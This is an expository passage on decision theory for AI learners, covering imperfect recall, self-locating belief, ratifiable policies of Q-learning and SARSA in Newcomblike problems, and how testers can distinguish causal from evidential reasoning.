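Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced a case in which the uncertainty comes from forgetting. A driver sits in a bar planning his way home. He needs to leave the highway at the second exit, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first. He therefore has to use the same probability p of continuing at each. In the bar, the expected payoff of this plan is

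p × (1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

It is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always continuing would give 1, and always exiting would give 0.

Now he reaches an intersection. Under this plan he is sure to reach the first and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so SIA weights the two in the ratio 1 to 2/3. CDT evaluates a change in his present action only, and assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 if he faces another intersection. Using the weights 1 and 2/3 directly, the values are:

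- exit: 1 × 0 + 2/3 × 4 = 8/3
- continue: 1 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/3 × 1 = 8/3

Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5 and makes both values 8/5. The driver is indifferent with or without this step, so he has no reason to abandon the plan he made in the bar.

This result depends on the driver treating his present action as a one-off. Suppose he instead assumes that he will use whatever p he picks now at any later intersection too, but keeps the probabilities 3/5 and 2/5. He then wants to continue with probability 1/3, which contradicts his plan. The only plan he would not want to change when reasoning this way is to continue with probability 4/9, and its expected payoff before he sets out is only about 1.19.

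Economists disagreed about which assumption was right. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein report that Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended the one-off view on the grounds that a driver at one intersection can't determine what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein responded by asking what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. An EDT agent would treat the change as evidence about his later action.

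Each theory can be paired with each rule for self-locating belief. The table below compares the four pairings in three problems. The first two columns of numbers give the driver's stable probability of continuing and its value in advance. The third gives the switching point in Newcomb's problem with $1 million and the 90% predictor described above. The last shows how large a prize Sleeping Beauty needs before she accepts a bet offered at every waking, in which she wins the prize if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails.

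| Theory and rule | Driver continues with probability | Value in advance | Newcomb switching point | Beauty bets if the prize is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 0.67 | 1.33 | $800,000 | $2 |
| CDT with SSA | 0.74 | 1.32 | $667,000 | $1 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.53 | 1.28 | $889,000 | $4 |
| EDT with SSA | 0.67 | 1.33 | $800,000 | $2 |

Only CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA recommend the ex ante optimal policy in all three problems. In the betting problem, for example, accepting every time costs Beauty $2 after tails, so she needs a prize above $2 to profit on average. With CDT and SSA, she would accept a prize of $1.10, because she gives heads a probability of 1/2 and ignores the other bet. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as a sort of money pump. EDT with SIA makes the opposite mistake by counting the second waking twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the cost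 of betting.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2017) extends the comparison to additive games, in which the payoffs from each waking add up. In these games, a CDT agent that follows SIA always maximizes its ex ante expected payoff, while one that follows the 1/2 answer sometimes doesn't. But Conitzer warns against inferring self-locating beliefs from odd choices in general, because the choices may have other causes. A tester can use the table to narrow down the pairings if the learner follows one of them, but can't use it to distinguish the two that recommend the best policy.

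### Taylor's theorem

In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor showed that the driver's indifference follows from a general theorem. She considered memoryless environments, in which an agent acts on its current observation alone and several states may look the same to it. A simulation is another state in which the agent acts. If the expected number of steps is finite, every ex ante optimal policy is consistent with CDT and SIA, meaning that an agent that follows the policy and uses CDT with SIA weights never expects a different action to do better than one the policy takes. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a similar result for finite decision problems.

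To see why, let N(x) be the expected number of times the agent visits state x under its policy. Let Q(x, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in state x this once and following the policy at every other step. Now suppose the agent changes its policy slightly. Whenever it sees observation o, it takes action a with probability ε more than before and action b with probability ε less. For small ε, its ex ante expected utility changes by approximately

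ε × Σ N(x) × (Q(x, a) − Q(x, b))

where the sum runs over the states in which the agent sees o. Runs in which the change alters two actions have a probability of order ε², so they don't matter here.

The numbers N(x) are the SIA weights. The sum is therefore CDT's own comparison of a with b, apart from a constant factor. If the policy sometimes takes b and CDT prefers a, the sum is positive, and a small shift toward a raises the ex ante expected utility. So the policy wasn't optimal. For the driver, with a = continue and b = exit, the sum is

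1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6p

This is the slope of his ex ante payoff, 4p − 3p², and it is zero at p = 2/3.

The converse fails because CDT can reject a policy only if a small change would improve it. A comment under *CDT=EDT=UDT* gives an example with new payoffs for the driver: 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 for continuing past both. He should always continue. But if he expects always to exit, he knows he is at the first intersection and expects that if he continued now, he would exit at the second and get 0. CDT with SIA therefore approves of always exiting, although this gives him 1 instead of 2. It also approves of continuing with probability 1/4, where he is indifferent between exiting and continuing. That policy has an expected payoff of 0.875, the lowest of any policy.

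The commenter called this reasoning crazy. It is a coordination failure like the one that can keep two people with a common goal in a bad equilibrium, except that here the two are one driver at different times. But a learner stuck on exiting may not be reasoning this way. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the policies consistent with CDT and SIA are exactly those that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Methods that improve a policy by small steps search for such points, while finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. A learner could therefore get stuck because of how it searches, without having any beliefs about which intersection it is at.

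### EDT with self-sampling

The researcher Caspar Oesterheld gave a parallel argument for EDT with SSA. Suppose the agent sees o at n moments in some history. SSA gives each of these moments 1/n of the history's probability. An EDT agent assumes that it will act the same way at all n moments, so the history's utility is the same whichever moment it is at. Adding up the n equal shares gives

P(history | policy, o) × U(history)

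with no trace of n. Conditioning on o means dropping the histories without o and dividing by the probability that o occurs at all. What the agent does when it sees o can't affect that probability or the dropped histories. EDT with SSA therefore chooses the response to o that is best ex ante, as long as the rest of the policy stays the same.

The driver problem has only one observation, so EDT with SSA allows only ex ante optimal plans. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, it recommends always continuing. *CDT=EDT=UDT* originally claimed that CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA and an early version of UDT were equivalent. It withdrew the claim after Wei Dai, the commenter who had given the example with these payoffs, pointed out that the three differ in how well they coordinate decisions made at different moments. CDT with SIA can fail to coordinate even moments with the same observation. EDT with SSA coordinates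 those moments but can still fail to coordinate moments with different observations. UDT can probably coordinate at least some moments with different observations.

Oesterheld's argument also assumes that an agent's response to one observation is no evidence about its response to another. Conitzer showed in 2015 that the result fails without this assumption. Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty once after heads, in a blue or red room picked at random, and twice after tails, once in each room. If she sees blue, the probability of tails under SSA is 2/3, because a blue room is certain after tails and has only a 50% chance after heads. At each waking she can accept a bet that pays $3 for heads and costs $1 for tails. Before the experiment, the expected value of accepting every time is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = $0.50. But if she takes her decision in the blue room as evidence of what she does in the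 red room, the expected value of accepting under EDT is 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = −$0.33, so she refuses.

The copies of a learner often see different things during testing. A tester who changes the screen color to tell two copies apart may change what EDT recommends, even though both copies reason in the same way.

### When the predictor isn't a simulation

Taylor's theorem covers predictors that run the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether self-locating beliefs can also reconcile CDT with the best policy when a predictor or twin depends on the agent in another way. They describe this dependence by a function F from the agent's policy to that of the predictor or twin. They define "ex ante optimal" as EDT would, by conditioning on the policy. If a predictor reads genes, intervening on the policy after birth wouldn't change the prediction, so an ex ante version of CDT could still recommend taking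 both boxes.

Their main example has twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If she does, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Otherwise Dorothea gets 0 and 2. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, then each time Theodora cooperates with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

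Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise, although her behavior looks nothing like a simulation. With six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, Dorothea would have a 6/7 probability of being a simulation under SIA. Given that belief, CDT permits cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy and is worth about 2.19. It also permits always defecting, which is worth 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy available.

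Cooper and colleagues have four ways of constructing such beliefs. What each requires of F, and what it achieves, is as follows:

| Approach | Condition on F | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | A polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients | CDT approves of every ex ante optimal policy |
| Increasingly accurate simulations | Continuous | Some sequence of policies that CDT approves of converges to the set of optimal policies |
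| Simulations that match F only near the agent's policy | Differentiable | CDT approves of every ex ante optimal policy |
| No simulations | Differentiable | CDT approves of every ex ante optimal policy |

The coefficients in the first condition are those of a polynomial in the probabilities of all the actions. The formula above has a negative term, but it can be rewritten without one using both p and 1 − p. But F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails the condition. A twin with this F always cooperates if the agent chooses by a fair coin, and never cooperates if the agent always does the same thing. No finite number of simulated choices could produce this behavior, because a fair coin sometimes lands the same way every time, and the twin would then mistake the agent for one that never varies.

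The second approach approximates F by applying it to the frequencies in increasingly large samples of simulated choices. Its guarantee is weaker, and for some odd sequences of approximations, many other policies are also limits. The third approach lets the simulations depend on the policy the agent expects to follow. CDT needs to evaluate only small departures from that policy, so the simulations don't have to be accurate for other policies.

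In the fourth approach, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding, the agent assigns some probability to being the prediction itself. The weight on this possibility depends on how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the agent's policy. Suppose an agent expects to one-box and faces a 90% predictor. One valid choice gives the prediction a weight of 8/9 and the real agent a weight of 1. If the agent is the prediction, one-boxing fills the box with probability 0.9 and two-boxing leaves it empty. If a full box holds $1 million, the weighted gain from one-boxing is 8/9 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, the usual switching point. The third and fourth approaches apply in the same cases and allow the same policies. The first approach also allows the same policies in the cases where it applies.

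These beliefs are peculiar because an agent has to think it may be a prediction even when it has no reason to think that anyone is simulating it. In Cooper and colleagues' version of the twin dilemma, where the twins wear different-colored shoes, the agent even has to consider that it may be the twin whose shoes it isn't wearing. To justify this, they suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves, so an agent should treat a prediction as a copy of itself if the prediction always matches its action. Someone who rejects this justification can accept the theorems and still say that CDT recommends two boxes.

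The results also have a limit. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100 and not drinking is worth 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink also expects the wine to be good, so CDT recommends drinking it. Thinking that it may be the predictor doesn't help the agent, because poisoning a bottle that nobody will drink makes no difference. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT rejects the best policy here under any self-locating beliefs that meet two conditions. The agent must allow that it may be any exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and expect its choice to influence what that copy does. It must also assign zero probability to situations that can't occur under its policy.

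F isn't continuous in this problem, because it jumps as soon as the probability of drinking rises above zero. The example would be hard to use as a test, since a learner that sometimes acts at random will always have some chance of drinking.

### Can a tester exclude these beliefs?

The theorems show that CDT and an updateless theory can agree on a policy. The theories still differ, because the CDT agent holds other copies and predictions fixed when it evaluates an action, and it may also approve of worse policies. But a tester who observes only the policy can't tell whether the learner chose it for updateless reasons or because of its self-locating beliefs.

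A learner that is told its choice is real may still believe it is in a simulation. If the predictor's simulation includes the same message, the learner can't use the message to tell whether it is being simulated. If only the real learner sees the message, it can take one box without the message and both boxes with it, which makes the prediction wrong. A tester who uses simulation must therefore choose between an accurate predictor and a learner that knows it is real.

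The belief may also be correct. Tewolde and colleagues note that another agent might simulate an AI agent to check that it will be trustworthy later. If the tester predicts a learner by running it, some of the learner's choices take place in simulations.

The tester can instead use a predictor that doesn't run the learner, such as one that extrapolates from the learner's past choices. A learner that knows this has no ordinary reason to think it is simulated, though it may still identify with the prediction, as Cooper and colleagues suggest. A CDT agent without that unusual view takes both boxes. However, such a predictor is likely to be less accurate, and its predictions may not depend on the learner's decision rule in the way FDT requires.

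Another option is to reward the learner in each run only for that run's outcome. A learner that cares only about the reward in its current run gains nothing by influencing a different run, so CDT recommends taking both boxes even if the learner is sure that it is a simulation. The same is true of the twin dilemma whenever each twin wants only its own reward, where CDT recommends defecting. Cooperation in the twin dilemma is therefore better evidence against CDT than one-boxing is, provided the tester has checked that the learner doesn't care about the other copy's reward.

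Memory loss is easier to control than simulation. The tester can number the rounds and give the learner a complete record of what it has seen and done, so that no two moments in a run look the same. SIA and SSA then give the same probabilities within that run. Tewolde and colleagues point out that designers usually know exactly what an AI agent will remember, something rarely known about people. But the learner can't use the record to work out whether the whole run is a simulation, since a simulated learner would have the same record.

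Even if the tester can't rule out these beliefs, in some problems they don't make CDT agree with the best policy. Cooper and colleagues discuss one in which an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or decline. A predictor first simulates the agent. If the simulated agent takes a box, the predictor puts $3 in the other one. If the simulated agent declines, the predictor puts $3 in a random box.

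The best policy depends on whether the simulation and the real agent make the same random choices. If each tosses its own coin to pick a box, they pick different boxes half the time, and taking a box earns $0.50 on average. If they share the same random numbers, the real agent always picks the box that the simulation picked and loses $1, so it should decline. EDT and FDT both recommend declining in this case. But if the agent expects to decline, CDT recommends taking a box, as long as the agent gives any probability to being the real one. An agent that expects to decline thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, so if it is the real agent, taking one is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. If it is the simulation, its choice only moves money that the real agent won't collect.

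A tester can set this up with a program by starting both runs from the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The tester should tell the learner about the seed and also run a version with independent seeds. A learner that declines in both versions may dislike gambling. One that declines only when the runs share a seed is responding to the correlation between them. A CDT agent's belief that it might be a simulation doesn't explain that response.

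## Predicting the behavior of learners that value single actions

The simplest reinforcement learners cannot represent the possibility that they are in a simulation. They keep a running estimate of each action's reward and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. We can therefore work out what they will do in Newcomb's problem before running them, although the answer depends on exactly how the predictor works.

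### How Q-learning and SARSA work

Q-learning and SARSA are two standard algorithms of this kind. Each keeps a table of Q-values, with one entry for every state s and action a. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the learner will get from now on if it takes a in s. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ per step. After the learner takes a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state, it updates the entry:

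Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × V)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1, and V is an estimate of the new state's value. In Q-learning, V is the highest Q-value in the new state. In SARSA, it is the Q-value of the action the learner takes next.

If a problem has only one state and γ is 0, the two algorithms are the same, and each entry tracks the average reward for its action. For example, if α is 0.1 and the current estimate is 6, a reward of 10 raises the estimate to 6.4. Setting γ to 0 also removes any direct incentive to increase rewards in later rounds, as a repeated version of Newcomb's problem requires.

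The learner also needs a rule for turning Q-values into choices. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise explores by picking another action at random. A softmax learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is the temperature. When the temperature is high, all actions are about equally likely, and when it is close to zero, the learner almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Designers usually reduce ε or β gradually during training.

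### Environments that respond to the policy

Bell and colleagues studied these algorithms in environments that respond to the learner's policy. One of their examples is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, without other drivers knowing which. Careful driving might do better in this experiment because it prevents accidents. But if a company then sells cars that always drive carefully, people will find out and cut in front of them, so the experiment overestimates how well a policy of careful driving does.

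"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" defines a Newcomblike decision process (NDP). Like a Markov decision process, an NDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor γ. But its transitions and rewards can depend on the learner's policy as well as on the state and the action, so the outcome may depend on how likely the learner was to take an action it didn't take. The environment can respond to the policy in any way, whereas game theory usually assumes that other players respond in the way that is best for them.

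Most of their results are about continuous NDPs, in which a small change in the policy affects transitions and rewards only slightly. This condition holds when a predictor estimates the policy by running the learner several times and counting its choices.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state. The transparent box is worth 5, and the opaque box is worth 10 if it is full. Let x be the probability of one-boxing under the learner's policy. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability x, using its own random draw. The average payoffs are:

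- one-boxing: 10x
- two-boxing: 5 + 10x
- the policy as a whole: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always take one box, but under any policy, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that starts at x = 0.5 responds to this difference by taking both boxes more often. This lowers the payoffs of both actions by the same amount, so two-boxing still pays 5 more. If this continues until the learner always takes both boxes, it earns 5 per round, down from 7.5 at the start.

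Reinforcement learning algorithms normally rely on the Bellman optimality equation, which equates the value of a state under the best policy with the value of the best action there. The equation fails in this problem because the state is worth 10 under the policy of always one-boxing, but the best action would yield 15.

### What the learners can converge to

A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the policy is being followed. Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly* ratifiable if no action, including those it never takes, would give a higher average reward than the actions it takes. In the Newcomb problem above, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

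Their main theorem is that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable policy, at least in the states that the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The learner is greedy in the limit, so the probability that it takes an action with the highest Q-value, or very nearly the highest, approaches 1.
2. Its Q-values are accurate in the limit. If the policy converges, they approach the true average payoffs under the final policy.

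To see why the theorem holds, suppose the policy converges and the final policy sometimes takes an action worth 2 less than the best action. As the policy converges, the Q-values approach the true payoffs, so this action's Q-value eventually stays at least 1 below the highest Q-value. A learner that is greedy in the limit then takes the action with a probability that shrinks to zero, so the final policy never takes it, which contradicts the assumption.

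Bell and colleagues show that the second condition holds for Q-learning and SARSA in every continuous NDP, if the learner stores its Q-values in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and reduces its learning rate at a suitable speed. The theorem also applies to a learner that stores its estimates in a neural network, as long as those estimates become accurate.

A learner that stops exploring may never find out what reward some actions would give under its final policy. The theorem then guarantees only *weak* ratifiability, which means that all the actions the policy takes give the same reward. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always one-boxing. For example, a learner might try two-boxing a few times early on and get 5 each time because the predictor expects it to take both boxes. If it later settles on one-boxing and never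 tries two-boxing again, it won't discover that two-boxing would now give 15. A learner may therefore one-box in this problem only because it explored too little.

Every continuous NDP has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. To prove this, Bell and colleagues hold the environment's response to a policy π fixed, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, and consider the best policies in that process. A fixed-point theorem then shows that for some π, the best policies include π itself.

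Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. In Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's poisoned wine problem, for example, an agent that never drinks would do better to drink, and one that might drink would do better not to.

A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose a learner plays a coordination game with an opponent who draws an action from the learner's own policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A with probability 1/3 are all strongly ratifiable, with average payoffs of 2, 1 and 2/3. The theorem doesn't determine which one the learner will converge to.

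A ratifiable policy can be much worse than the best one. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the policy takes action 1 with probability x, and the average payoffs are:

- action 1: 1 − 100 × (x − 1/2)²
- action 2: −100 × (x − 1/2)²

The best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But the reward for action 1 is always 1 higher than the reward for action 2, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take action 1, which earns −24.

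### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, the best policy isn't strongly ratifiable. In "Death in Damascus", it is. The agent is in Damascus and can stay there or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted the agent's policy and waits in one of the two cities. In Bell and colleagues' version, surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If y is the probability that the agent goes to Aleppo, Death is there with probability y, so the average payoffs are:

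- Damascus: 10y
- Aleppo: 10 × (1 − y)

The policy as a whole is worth 20 × y × (1 − y), which reaches its maximum of 5 at y = 1/2. The two cities have the same value only at this y, so tossing a fair coin is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

Because a learner that picked its actions at random for any other reason would also choose each city half the time, Bell and colleagues ran their experiments on an asymmetric version. In this version, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0:

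- Damascus: 10y
- Aleppo: 5 × y + 10 × (1 − y) = 10 − 5y

These are equal when 15y = 10, so the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Both cities then yield about 6.67, and no other policy yields more. Always going to Aleppo yields 5.

A softmax learner can converge to this policy even though its temperature approaches zero. It goes to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus when Aleppo's Q-value is higher by β × ln 2, which is about 0.07 at a temperature β of 0.1. As the temperature falls, this gap has to shrink. If the temperature falls too quickly, the learner may settle on one city before its estimates are accurate enough.

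Bell and colleagues tested this by lowering the temperature at different speeds. They counted a run as successful if the learner's Q-value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. This Q-value is 5 for a learner that always goes to Aleppo and 6.67 for one that mixes correctly. They did at least 20,000 runs at each speed and found that learners converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough.

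An ε-greedy learner with a shrinking ε can't converge in either version, because it always strongly favors one action and the only ratifiable policy is a mixture. In the original version, a learner whose Q-values are averages of all past payoffs can alternate between long periods in Damascus and long periods in Aleppo. Overall, it goes to each city about half the time, as it would under the ratifiable policy. But Death usually predicts its choice within each period, so with ε = 0.01 the learner earns about 0.2 per round instead of 5. To distinguish this alternation from the ratifiable mixture, a tester has to record the learner's policy in each round as well as how often it took each action.

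### Learners that never settle

Softmax learners can also fail to converge, however slowly they cool. Bell and colleagues prove this for the Repellor Problem, which has three actions. Its only ratifiable policy takes each action with probability 1/3. The payoffs include a term that raises an action's payoff when it is more common than the others, but this term has an effect only when all three probabilities are above 1/4. For example, when the probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the payoffs are about 2.00, 1.84 and 1.80. The most common action has the highest payoff, so the learner takes it even more often and moves away from the ratifiable policy. It can't converge to any other policy either, because no other policy is ratifiable.

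That problem is artificial, but a version of rock-paper-scissors seems to have the same effect. The opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The best policy is to play the same action every time, since every game is then a draw. But if the learner always plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper would win. Once the learner has moved to paper, scissors would win. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three equally often, which earns an average of −3 per game. In the experiments, softmax learners didn't converge, and ε-greedy learners cycled through the actions in longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues suspect but haven't proved that neither kind can converge in this game.

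They also ask how often a learner takes each action in the long run if its policy never settles. For problems with one state and a learner whose exploration dies out, they prove that if these frequencies converge, all the actions the learner keeps taking with positive frequency give the same reward when a policy takes only that action. In the Newcomb problem, always one-boxing gives a reward of 10 and always two-boxing gives 5, so if the frequencies converge, the learner must take one of the two actions almost all the time, though not necessarily two-boxing.

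An ε-greedy learner with ε fixed at 0.01, whose Q-values are averages of all past payoffs, can end up mostly one-boxing or mostly two-boxing, depending on which it prefers at first. While it prefers one-boxing, one-boxing pays about 10 and its rare trials of two-boxing pay about 15. Once two-boxing has the higher average, the learner switches. The predictor then expects two-boxing, so two-boxing pays only about 5, the average for two-boxing soon drops, and the learner switches back. The two averages balance when the learner prefers two-boxing in about 1% of rounds, so it takes one box about 98% of the time. But if it prefers two-boxing from the start, its trials of one-boxing pay almost nothing, and it normally keeps taking both boxes.

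This doesn't contradict the main theorem, because the one-boxing learner's policy never converges. It one-boxes because each Q-value combines payoffs from periods when it had different policies. It did most of its one-boxing while the predictor expected one-boxing, so one-boxing is correlated with a full box in its records.

An experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) shows the same effect. A Q-learner plays a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player's move is the learner's own action from the previous round. Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, and the learner ignores rewards from later rounds (γ = 0). With ε = 0.1, it still kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An ε-greedy learner usually repeats its last action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting. This kept its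 value estimates for the two actions close together. In the other two runs, the estimate for cooperation fell over time.

A softmax learner that cools slowly should avoid this effect in the Newcomb problem. If its Q-values start out equal, x starts at 0.5 and then falls, so one-boxing yields at most 5 on average and two-boxing at least 5. Two learners with the same Q-values and the same update rule can therefore end up making opposite choices only because they explore differently.

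### When the predictor tracks the action

The predictor in these problems knows the policy but not which action the learner will draw from it. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor instead forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out in a footnote that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. With the same boxes and an accuracy of 99%, the payoffs are:

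- one-boxing: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- two-boxing: 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 15 = 5.1

These values don't depend on x, so each action's expected payoff stays the same as the learner's policy changes. The usual guarantees for Q-learning therefore apply, and the learner converges to one-boxing. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in the EDT calculation. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), SARSA likewise learned the action with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem.

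So the same algorithm with the same settings can look causal in one version and evidential in the other. Bell and colleagues think the policy-reading version is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while someone who knows its source code can work out the probability of each action. But someone who also knows the random seed can predict the action itself. A tester can build both versions by changing only whether the predictor has access to the learner's random numbers.

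There are also cases in between. Suppose the predictor foresees the actual action in a fraction w of rounds, picked at random, and otherwise draws its prediction from the policy. The average payoffs are then:

- one-boxing: 10 × (w + (1 − w) × x)
- two-boxing: 5 + 10 × (1 − w) × x

With prizes of 5 and 10, one-boxing pays more when w is above 0.5, whatever x is. With the usual prizes, the threshold is only 0.001. If a tester intends to build a policy-reading predictor but gives it access to the learner's seed in one round out of 500, one-boxing pays more on average. Few learners would detect such a small difference, because the random contents of the box vary by $1,000,000. Such small leaks don't matter with prizes of 5 and 10.

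A predictor's measured accuracy doesn't show whether its predictions depend on the learner's actual action or only on its policy. If a learner takes both boxes 99.5% of the time, a predictor that draws from the learner's policy will be right in about 99% of rounds, so "Q-learning against a 99% accurate predictor" could describe either case. The word "perfect" is also ambiguous. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* calls a predictor perfect if it predicts one-boxing as often as the policy chooses it. If the policy one-boxes 70% of the time and such a predictor makes its own draw, the prediction matches the action in only 58% of rounds. Two-boxing always pays 1 more in that paper's version, so once its policy settles, a learner that values single actions has no reason to one-box at any accuracy. The paper's own agent, which scores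 whole policies, one-boxes if the accuracy is above 0.55. Anyone reporting a learner's choice therefore has to state what the prediction depends on.

### Does convergence to ratifiable policies amount to following CDT?

The argument for yes is that exploration supplies the randomized experiments from which a CDT agent could learn. Once a learner's policy has settled, its random choices of action are such an experiment, provided the predictor knows only the policy. The Q-values then estimate E[U | do(a)], and the learner takes the action with the highest estimate. A CDT agent certain that it followed a strongly ratifiable policy would also have no reason to depart from it.

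This also applies to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Bell and colleagues note that in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it, meaning that neither could gain by changing their policy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that training a language model against copies of itself also reinforced defection.

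When a prediction depends only on an agent's policy, an EDT agent that knows its own policy makes the same choices as a CDT agent, because its action gives it no new evidence about the prediction. Two-boxing against such a predictor is therefore evidence for CDT only if one can rule out EDT with self-knowledge. This is hard to rule out for a Q-learner, because its estimates come from its own behavior and, once the policy has settled, describe the reward each action gets under that policy.

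The predictor that tracks the action seems to count against CDT more directly. A CDT agent that knows the prediction comes first takes both boxes, while the Q-learner takes one. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses the same idea to conclude more generally that an agent that does what has worked well in the past follows EDT. The table below gives the choices of a learner that has settled on a policy after enough exploration. In the middle column, the twin draws its own action from the shared policy. In the right-hand column, the prediction or the twin's action tracks the learner's actual action with high accuracy.

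| Problem | Depends on the policy | Depends on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate |
| Transparent Newcomb | Both boxes | Both boxes |

In transparent Newcomb, the learner keeps a separate Q-value for each action it can take when it sees a full box. Two-boxing always pays more in that situation, even if the learner rarely sees a full box because it tends to two-box. The middle column matches CDT's recommendations. An EDT agent that knows its policy matches both columns. FDT and updateless EDT match neither column, because they recommend one-boxing in transparent Newcomb.

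A defender of the CDT reading can reply that the learner receives only rewards, so it doesn't know that the prediction comes first. If a CDT agent had no other information and saw that the box was full in 99% of the rounds in which a random draw picked one-boxing, it would reasonably conclude that one-boxing fills the box. A CDT agent with this mistaken belief would also match both columns. A Q-learner learns the same Q-values whether the box is filled before or after the choice, because the rewards are the same.

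The theorem also gives more information about some of these problems than CDT does. For example, plain CDT gives no stable recommendation in "Death in Damascus". Requiring choices to be ratifiable is an addition to CDT, and philosophers still disagree about whether rational choices must meet this requirement. Softmax learners meet it in the asymmetric version without using any principle about which choices are rational, because whenever they go to one city too often, their estimates change in a way that makes them go there less.

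With a program this simple, the tester can also read the code. A Q-learner averages the rewards that followed each action, without a causal model or any step that represents an intervention. In the strictest of the three senses of following a theory, which requires the learner to compute what the theory prescribes, this is closer to EDT than to CDT. But the averages equal E[U | a] only for the mixture of policies the learner had while collecting them. If it spent long periods one-boxing and long periods two-boxing, an action is evidence about the prediction, and the learner may take one box. If its policy was nearly constant, conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same number, and the learner takes both boxes.

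## Predicting the behavior of learners that score whole policies

A Q-learner estimates the value of each action separately. A learner that scores whole policies follows one policy for a while, records the total reward, and keeps the policy if it earned more than the others it tried. Such a learner can take one box in Newcomb's problem where a Q-learner takes both, and can refuse blackmail that a Q-learner would pay.

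### Keeping the policy that earned the most

Evolution is one process that scores whole policies. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) models a population of players who meet predictors at random. The predictors can see which of two types a player belongs to. "Backtrackers" take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utilities, so they take one box. Players of the other type ignore it and take both. In this model, evolution favors the backtrackers.

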